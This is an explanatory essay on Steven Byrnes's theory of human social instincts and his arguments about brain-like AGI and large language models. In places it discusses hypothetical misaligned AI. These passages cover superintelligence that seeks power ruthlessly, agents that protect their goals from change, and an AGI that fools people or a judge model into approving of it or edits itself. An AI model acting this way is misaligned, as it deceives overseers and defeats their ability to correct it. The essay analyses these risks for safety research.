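The brainstem can train a Thought Assessor for salt because it can detect salt through taste, but it has no sense that directly detects a friend's sadness. The 2022 post offered only examples of the kind of mechanism that might work. Byrnes admitted in the comments that if no plausible explanation of social instincts were compatible with learning from scratch, he would have to throw out most of his model of the brain.

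### Whether kindness comes free

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that people may need no special drive to be kind, because empathy arises by default in any brain that learns to predict reward. Such a brain represents "I am eating" and "she is eating" in similar ways, so a predictor trained on one's own meals will also assign some value to hers. Millidge thinks evolution has often reduced this empathy, for example towards rivals.

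Byrnes answered in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with a comparison of tofu and feta. They look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make someone like feta. Once someone has tasted both, the brain learns a separate value for each. The same learning should separate "I am eating tofu" from "Ahmed is eating tofu", since watching Ahmed eat doesn't let the observer taste the tofu or fill their stomach. Byrnes concedes that the two thoughts will always share some neurons, such as those for the idea of tofu, and that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. But he thinks the shared pleasure would disappear almost at once unless some evolved mechanism protected it.

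One commenter objected that being nice benefits people in nearly every environment, so they could learn it from ordinary rewards. Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits when their situation changes. Driving was illegal for him as a child, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' happiness, even while they depend on them. The commenter's theory could explain a lot of considerate behaviour, but a person who had learned kindness this way would have no reason to stay kind when it stopped benefiting them.

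### One encounter, step by step

Byrnes published his own answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and rewrote large parts of it in April and May 2026. To see how it works, suppose Maya is at her desk when her friend Zoe walks up, says "hey" and looks miserable.

Over the years, Maya's cortex has learned that tears and slumped shoulders go with misery, partly from her own bad days. One of her Thought Assessors has learned which concepts in her cortex go with displeasure, which is an innate signal in her Steering Subsystem. Byrnes calls this kind of assessor an "interoceptive concept finder", since interoception is the sense of one's own body and feelings. It learns only while Maya is paying attention to how she feels. When she reads about a furious hero, the concept of rage is active in her cortex although she may be calm, and learning from that mismatch would make the assessor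 unreliable.

When Zoe arrives, innate detectors in Maya's brainstem respond to a human face, voice and gait. These detectors recognise only simple patterns, but they can trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex (until April 2026, he called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag). Maya's eyes and attention turn to Zoe, so her cortex is now thinking about Zoe.

The reflex also briefly cuts off Maya's attention to her own feelings. Her concepts of feelings no longer have to match her own state, so they settle on misery, which fits the rest of the thought, including Zoe's face. The concept finder then signals displeasure, as it would if Maya were miserable. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this signal to a circuit that treats it as Zoe's displeasure. This takes a fraction of a second, and Maya may not notice it.

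The concept finder is not learning during that moment, so Byrnes's own argument about tofu does not apply. Maya herself is fine, so if the concept finder were still learning, it would come to treat Zoe's misery as a false alarm and stop responding.

Byrnes draws the last step as a wiring diagram, but it is roughly a product, r = a × f × p, where r is Maya's reward. The factor p is how pleased Zoe seems, and it is negative if she seems miserable. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The factor a is the jump in Maya's physiological arousal when she recognises Zoe, which tracks how much is at stake for Maya. Since Zoe is a friend, her misery gives Maya a negative reward, and the thought of cheering her up becomes attractive. If Zoe were an enemy, r would be positive and Maya would enjoy seeing her miserable. If Zoe were Maya's boss, a would be larger and Maya would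 react more strongly.

Maya can also feel bad about Zoe when she is alone, because another Thought Assessor has learned to trigger the reflex when Maya thinks of Zoe. But the circuit handles only feelings. If Maya imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, her Steering Subsystem can't use that information, because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

A commenter suggested a simpler mechanism, in which people react innately to facial expressions. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, but the commenter had also mentioned cues in the voice, which blind people can hear. The commenter also asked why people don't persuade themselves that their friends are happy and enjoy the reward. Byrnes answered that people can't just choose to believe what they know is false, though motivated reasoning sometimes leads them to believe it. Part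 of his reasoning depends on details of brain algorithms that he refuses to discuss publicly, so readers can't check it.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors, and fairly confident about how the brain reads another person's feelings. He calls the drives he proposes, which combine these parts, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Sympathy Reward

In November 2025 Byrnes wrote about what this circuit would do in everyday life. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards by whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

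| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering. Byrnes thinks it also underlies much moral reasoning, because a principle such as preventing suffering appeals to people partly through the feelings it evokes. But someone who feels bad about another person's pain can also get relief by looking away. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as secretly fine, or they can focus on a deformity instead of the face, so that the social attention reflex never fires.

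The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes an experiment that fits this account. People dehumanised a stigmatised person when they expected empathy to be exhausting, but the effect went away when the researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring. The result supports the idea, shared by many theories, that people avoid sympathy that they expect to be exhausting, but it doesn't test the circuit. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks people do so partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

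Byrnes says people can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears or LaMDA, a chatbot that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help. Since the reward depends on how others seem to feel, it also gives people some motive to override what others want, for example by slipping antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this.

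### Approval Reward

Approval Reward needs no extra mechanism. When Zoe said "hey", she was thinking about Maya as Maya's circuit fired, and the same is true of most conversations and most eye contact. The circuit responds only to how Zoe seems to feel, but over time Maya is rewarded mainly when Zoe feels good while interacting with her, so Maya learns to want Zoe to like her. Byrnes built this argument around an innate detector for eye contact in the November 2025 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, but has since simplified it.

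*Social drives 2* uses this reward to explain a wide range of behaviour. People seek credit and avoid blame, which can make them helpful but can also make them hide problems and flatter their superiors. They also seek prestige and follow the norms of people they admire, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds.

Byrnes uses the word "pride" for what people feel when they imagine this approval. Imagined approval is weaker than a real compliment but available at any time, and he guesses that some people turn to it 10,000 times a day. He noticed that when someone important to him praises a blog post, he immediately wants to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph.

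Approval Reward depends on what a person is thinking, unlike the behaviorist rewards that Byrnes expects would teach an AI not to get caught. It can discourage people from breaking a rule even when they are sure nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape does not immediately stop the anxiety. He claims only that Approval Reward has some short-term effect in such cases, perhaps a very small one.

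The reward also shapes which desires people regard as their own. In *Intuitive Self-Models*, an eight-part series from 2024, Byrnes argued that people feel a desire is their own if they like the thought of themselves having it. When people think about themselves, they tend to consider how they look to others, so they are more likely to identify with desires that others admire. Someone whose friends admire walkers and laugh at readers may think of walking as what they really want and of reading in bed as an addiction. With bookish friends, the same person might attribute the walks to restlessness.

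A commenter doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Once punishment is common, joining in shows onlookers what you value, but this doesn't explain how the punishment started. Byrnes proposed that it starts with ordinary conflicts of interest. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Alice begins to treat Beth as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns to read such anger as a sign of what a person values, and people can then show anger to win approval. Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how Beth's status changes from friend to enemy.

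### Why warnings of ruthless AI sound alien

In December 2025 Byrnes applied these ideas to a long-running disagreement about AI. Researchers who think alignment is hard expect powerful AIs to seek power ruthlessly. Many other people find this bizarre, because humans are intelligent and mostly don't behave that way. Byrnes is one of the pessimists, but he thought they had never properly explained why humans are different. He attributed the difference to Approval Reward, and traced six clashes of intuition to it.

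For example, theories of rational agents predict that an agent will protect its goals from change, but people are happy for their goals to change as they grow up. The theories also make deference seem unnatural, but people often defer willingly. Even saving up for a car usually feels good from the start because the saver takes pride in it, though it looks like a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Someone who assumes every mind has these feelings will find the pessimists' warnings absurd. Byrnes thinks the real disagreement is about whether future AIs will have anything like Approval Reward.

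Some commenters thought Byrnes had judged humans too generously. People often treat distant strangers and outsiders callously, and one commenter argued that humans really are ruthless power-seekers whose most effective methods happen to look cooperative. Another thought the argument should make Byrnes more hopeful. If human ability doesn't depend on ruthless planning, developers might find that the cheapest route to human-level AI includes something like Approval Reward. A third worried that an AGI would learn to fool people into approving of it, or would edit itself. Byrnes said he had similar strong concerns but no proof that the idea must fail.

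The most damaging comment was that "Approval Reward" can explain almost anything, including saving for a car, and that it was unclear what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. This is a fair criticism of the everyday examples. *Social drives 2* even treats rebels as following norms from somewhere else, and it is hard to imagine behaviour this would not cover. The claims about the proposed circuit are firmer and easier to test.

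### The evidence for the circuit

Neuroscientists have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, aggression and the search for company, so innate social circuits of some kind exist, but the circuit Byrnes describes is a conjecture. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that, to his knowledge, the neurons for friend and enemy are "not yet known to science". He expects them to be two of the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied, especially in humans.

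Rats help each other flexibly. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed only the trapped rats they felt friendly towards. But Byrnes points out that rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require simulating its feelings. The enemy half of his circuit would suggest that rats go out of their way to hurt rats they hate, but he found no evidence either way.

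Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a simulated agent that judges its plans only by its own predicted internal state. The agent behaved helpfully only when it was linked to its partner's condition, and observing the partner was not enough. This result fits Byrnes's view that empathy needs a dedicated mechanism, but a small artificial agent can't show which mechanism people have.

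Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about someone whose joy had brought them personal rewards, and that this lasted even when no rewards were involved. The result seems to conflict with Byrnes's argument about tofu, which implies that such concern should fade. However, in his model, people who bring good things also come to count as friends, and Sympathy Reward could then sustain the concern. The participants presumably already had normal social drives, so the experiment cannot show that learning alone is enough.

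Similarly, differences in personality are a weak test of the theory because it has enough adjustable parts to fit different explanations of the same case. Byrnes attributes sociopathy to low arousal, which would shrink the factor a and weaken both sympathy and the desire for approval, but not hunger. One reader, however, reported that she had no capacity for guilt but was extremely sensitive to other people's opinions. Byrnes suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it, though he stressed that he was speculating. She thought it more likely that she had suppressed it over the years because it was so painful.

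Brain measurements could undermine Byrnes's account more seriously. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and examining, one by one, the cell groups it connects to. If none of them reduced attention to a person's own feelings, the account would lose its central step. It would also be weakened if the concept finders kept learning while people attended to each other, because Byrnes argues that this would make them unlearn empathy. And because the circuit carries only feelings, an innate reaction to what someone else sees or thinks, with no feeling involved, would contradict the account. Byrnes also expects thrill-seekers and extraverts to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked and doesn't consider this a strong prediction.

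### Two plans and a missing field

Byrnes began 2025 hoping to turn this neuroscience into an alignment plan, and he compared the year's work to wading through waist-deep mud. By December he had sketched two plans, and he thought both had severe, perhaps unsolvable problems. One was the mediocre plan of planting a desire directly in the AGI. It already had a problem with an AGI that keeps learning, and he was also uneasy about a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

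The other plan was to give an AGI something like human social instincts. Its designers could fix f at a positive value, so that the AGI never counted anyone as an enemy or enjoyed their suffering. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would be reason enough for such an AGI to stand up to bullies. He is less sure that designers can remove spite without side effects. An AGI that had never felt an emotion might be unable to recognise it in others by simulating it, so the AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

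Byrnes's biggest concern was that social instincts may work as we want only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. Those conditions would have to last for as long as the AGI was running, and he doubted that developers could provide them.

On 8 December 2025 Byrnes called for a new field of reward function design and published an introduction to its concepts. He imagines developers who have nearly built a brain-like AGI but have no idea what to write for its reward function, and he wants them to have a literature to consult. He could not yet say what would happen if they put human social instincts there, and he left that question for 2026.

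## The dispute over large language models, 2023 to 2026

Byrnes's search for a safe reward function matters most if somebody builds a brain-like AGI. Most safety researchers instead expect large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to keep improving until they are superintelligent, meaning much better than people at almost everything. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance hold this view. He has publicly disagreed with them since 2023.

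### From a plateau to a permanent gap

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (April 2023), Byrnes defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks LLMs will stop short of radically changing the world, and he counted himself as one. He didn't argue for this view because, if his ideas about what LLMs lack were right, publishing them might help someone build a dangerous AI sooner.

Byrnes was writing for people who took the limits of LLMs as a reason to relax. The blogger Sarah Constantin, for example, had written a post explaining why she was "not an AI doomer", although she agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default and doubted only that larger LLMs would soon lead to it. Byrnes thought she should have picked another title. He argued that if LLMs fell short, someone would try something else, and that 10 or 20 years was long enough for a new kind of AI to appear and mature.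 He also thought a pause on giant training runs, which campaigners were then demanding, would probably backfire if the danger lay outside LLMs, because researchers who couldn't build bigger models would look for better algorithms.

In June 2026 he added a note to the post saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Each new version easily beats the last, but chess programs aren't going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others that a world-changing AI would need. This version of his view is clearer but harder to test. Progress that would disprove a plateau is compatible with a permanent gap elsewhere, so a test has to target the specific abilities he thinks LLMs will always be bad at.

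Byrnes does not follow LLMs closely, and he had not yet installed a coding agent when he spoke to Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in early 2026. He told Liron that he had never had a strong view on how far LLMs would get, but that they could now do more than he would have guessed.

### A brain in a box

"Foom" is slang for an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes defends a version of this idea that most of his colleagues consider obsolete. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and the human cortex has. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and people with that one brain design, hardly changed since the Stone Age, went on to invent farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without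 anyone running a research project. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to be able to do the same.

His forecasts follow from this, and he offers them as guesses.

| | Byrnes's guess in 2025 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level AGI | One gaming graphics card, though researchers would probably use about ten data-centre chips | The giant data centres behind LLMs |
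| Computation for training | A thousandth of what a leading LLM needed in 2022 | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs |
| Calendar time for that research | 0 to 2 years | |
| Arrival of superintelligence | Probably 5 to 25 years away | |

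He is not confident in the last figure. LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 in the five years to 2023, so he doesn't rule out superintelligence by 2030. He also thinks it could take more than 25 years.

If the other figures are right, tens of thousands of people around the world could train a superintelligence, and governments could not prevent it by watching a few large companies. Byrnes expects the developers to reach superintelligence before they release any product, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. AI assistants of the new kind would come too late to help with safety, because by the time they could do alignment research, finishing the superintelligence would be easier for them.

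Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to move quickly from skilled-human to superhuman ability because it would have to work out for itself what LLMs learn by copying people. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it superhuman then takes little more than extra training.

In a long reply, one commenter accepted that a new kind of AI might arrive but disputed how suddenly. The commenter expected early versions to be inefficient, and expected companies to run them on huge clusters or combine them with LLMs, which would spread the change over a longer period. The commenter also cited AlphaZero against Byrnes, estimating that each tenfold increase in computation raised the program's skill by two to four standard deviations of human ability. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman,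 a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would therefore take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, the commenter expected only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take roughly 40,000 times more computation.

Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance, arguing that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that is slow to remove and that he couldn't think of one. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, he expects them to find the missing details in 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. But the inefficiency of early versions could well be such an obstacle. If the finished algorithm needs one graphics card, a version a thousand times less efficient would still fit in a data centre that LLM companies already own. Those companies would probably see it working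 before anyone could train the efficient version in a basement, which would give some warning even if takeoff were still fast.

### Imitation and ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes explained why he expects the two kinds of AI to behave so differently. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that lead to the future it wants, which he thinks makes it ruthless by default, or it imitates people.

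LLMs mostly imitate people. Developers first train a model on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model then writes by outputting the tokens it predicts. If people in the text usually deal with a bug by reading the error message, the model does too. Byrnes says no human or animal learns like this. An LLM can output its prediction directly, but a person who hears a sentence still has to work out how to move their larynx to say it.

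Byrnes thinks LLMs are fairly obedient because they imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless. He thinks imitation also limits them, because there is no text to imitate for a science that doesn't exist yet. He imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore. Humans, who also had nobody supplying new training data, invented language, mathematics and the global economy. Byrnes doesn't think the LLMs would do anything comparable.

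He therefore expects one of two outcomes. LLMs may continue to rely on imitation and never become superintelligent, in which case another kind of AI eventually will. Or someone may take LLMs far beyond human knowledge, but only by training them so heavily on results that they lose the decency they acquired through imitation. He thinks the first is more likely and that both end in ruthless AI unless someone solves the alignment problem.

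After training LLMs by imitation, developers already reward them for correct answers in mathematics and working code. Byrnes thinks this adds only a little ability. In his interview with Liron, he cited research in which the original model, given a thousand attempts, could usually find the answer that the rewarded model gave first. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while he credits imitation with hundreds or thousands of bits. By August 2026 he had returned to the subject in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, arguing that imitation teaches a model something with every token, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to teach it anything new.

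This part of his case is the most likely to go out of date. As he told Liron, researchers outside the AI companies may not know the latest methods. Readers also pointed out that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training. They cited a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that it can sometimes create abilities the original model lacked.

Other readers accepted that LLMs would need to learn from results but doubted that this would make them ruthless. They argued that people's existing values shape what they learn from experience, and that developers could keep training a model's character as it learned. Byrnes replied that character training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to behave honestly. If everyone who made that promise had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. He therefore expects the method to work less well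 the further a model drifts from human text. Developers could instead have an unchanging copy of the model judge its behaviour, but he thinks a strongly trained model would learn to fool the judge and a weakly trained one would drift anyway. He admitted that the argument was hard to settle because it concerns a system that nobody has designed and that he considers impossible.

When Liron asked for his probability of doom, Byrnes reluctantly said 90%, the figure already attached to their earlier conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025). He places many people at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in a less pessimistic camp, with estimates of perhaps 5% to 50%. He compared himself to someone watching a film in which the hero is trapped with no way out, except that the real world has no screenwriters to think of something. He acknowledged that his trouble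 imagining how things could go well is partly a fact about him, so the figure is best read as a measure of how few solutions he can see.

### The linear algebra textbooks

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that an AI cannot acquire continual learning by imitation. He was referring to the way knowledge builds on knowledge over years, not to keeping track of facts. No set of notes, he argued, would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert. He was partly answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested that LLMs might manage with a longer context window, which is the text a model can take into account while it writes.

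Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, on a record of another program learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Byrnes does not expect the transformer to keep improving as the other program would. That program improves by changing its own weights, and the frozen transformer would have to simulate millions of those changes in its temporary activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but a real transformer can only produce the closest approximation it is able to compute. Similarly, he thinks an LLM can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning in between.

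In the comments, Byrnes proposed training an LLM on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. An LLM computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass nothing travels back down. It can therefore take only about as many steps that build on one another as it has layers before it must produce a token. For the next token it starts again from the bottom layer with the same weights, and it understands the textbooks no better than before. A student with the same books might need months, but her brain would change as she read, so she would eventually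 understand sentences that she couldn't follow in the first week.

A commenter replied that writing removes this limit. The model can read its own notes, so a chain of T tokens allows up to T × L steps in sequence. If the model worked out what a matrix was and explained it in familiar words, the early layers of later passes could pick up the idea at once. The model's stored internal record of that explanation would then work much like changed weights.

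Byrnes answered that the notes are just another chapter of the textbook. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, try several, and notice when one wasn't working. But the commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient.

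Byrnes is right that one pass has limited depth, but to support his conclusion he also has to show that useful progress requires many unfamiliar ideas at once, however well the notes break them down. Textbooks break ideas down for people, so a model's failure to learn from them would be weak evidence about notes it had learned to write for itself. But a model could follow written rules for multiplying matrices without understanding them, and Byrnes wouldn't count that as success. His requirement that the questions go beyond the books is a sensible way to distinguish understanding from following rules.

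The commenter's other reply, which could matter more in practice, is that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as learning linear algebra from nothing. Models already know statistics, programming and machine learning from their training, and there are still plenty of improvements to make that need few new concepts. LLMs could therefore do most of the work of inventing their successors even if Byrnes is right about the textbooks.

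Developers could also let a model's weights change. In February 2026 the company Sakana described a system that turns a document directly into a small set of extra weights. Byrnes liked the idea but said it was not continual learning in his sense. He believes no such addition will give LLMs that kind of learning, but he left this claim out of his March argument, which concerned only what a model can learn by imitation.

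Byrnes said nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. The closest evidence his readers offered came from attempts to train one network on the learning history of another. One reader cited a graph from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which the student improved much faster than its teacher. Byrnes objected that the student had probably already seen the teacher's later, better play, and so had learned the game rather than how to learn. The reader conceded the point for that graph, but still thought the student's results on unfamiliar tasks might count as evidence. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a method for choosing between slot machines. The network trained on 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. But it carries a memory from step to step, unlike a standard transformer, and the task is very simple. As a better test, Byrnes suggested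 ending the training data well before the teacher has mastered the game and seeing whether the student overtakes it.

### The results of autumn 2026

In the March discussion, Byrnes also offered evidence from existing LLMs. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models depend on concepts already in that data. People doing very original work reported that LLMs got confused and fell back on familiar ideas. Mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not produced useful new conceptual frames.

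A wave of AI results in mathematics followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

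A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. Byrnes had used the hypothesis as an example in *Foom & Doom 1* when answering people who thought someone would already have found a better kind of AI if one existed. He said the hypothesis had gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. The proof doesn't undermine that argument, since an idea can stay hidden for a long time. But it shows that AI can help find what generations of experts missed, which makes it less safe to assume, as he does, that humans will be the ones to discover the next kind of AI.

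These results refute the idea that AI can handle only problems close to ones people have already solved, unless "close" is used very loosely. They do not settle whether AI produces new conceptual frames, because a count of solved problems doesn't measure that. In September, 25 Fields Medalists drew a similar distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, saying that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. A fair test would be whether mathematicians take up concepts from the AI proofs and build on them. The results also don't bear on the sealed box, because a model can prove a theorem without spending years developing a field and remembering what it learned.

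Byrnes's comments on AI research are more doubtful. In June 2026 he wrote that LLMs would always be worse than humans at inventing a new kind of AI. He expected them to help in the way that standard programming tools like PyTorch and GitHub do, not to multiply the intellectual work going into the problem. In *Foom & Doom 1* he had made a similar comparison about alignment research.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal company data for its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even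 so, the estimate suggests that AI is contributing far more than an ordinary programming aid would. The assessment covers improvements to LLMs, though, and does not show AI inventing a new paradigm. Byrnes would also expect LLMs to do best on well-specified tasks.

Byrnes's post on imitation came before the autumn results, as did a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026. In the note, he argued that the long series of improvements LLMs have needed reflects their dependence on data and computation, so a brain-like AGI would not need a similar series.

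Byrnes has said that whether humans or LLMs invent the next kind of AI makes little difference to the alignment problem but could affect the timing. His estimate of 5 to 25 years assumes that research continues much as usual. If AI is already speeding up the search for new algorithms, and not only the improvement of LLMs, that estimate is probably too long.
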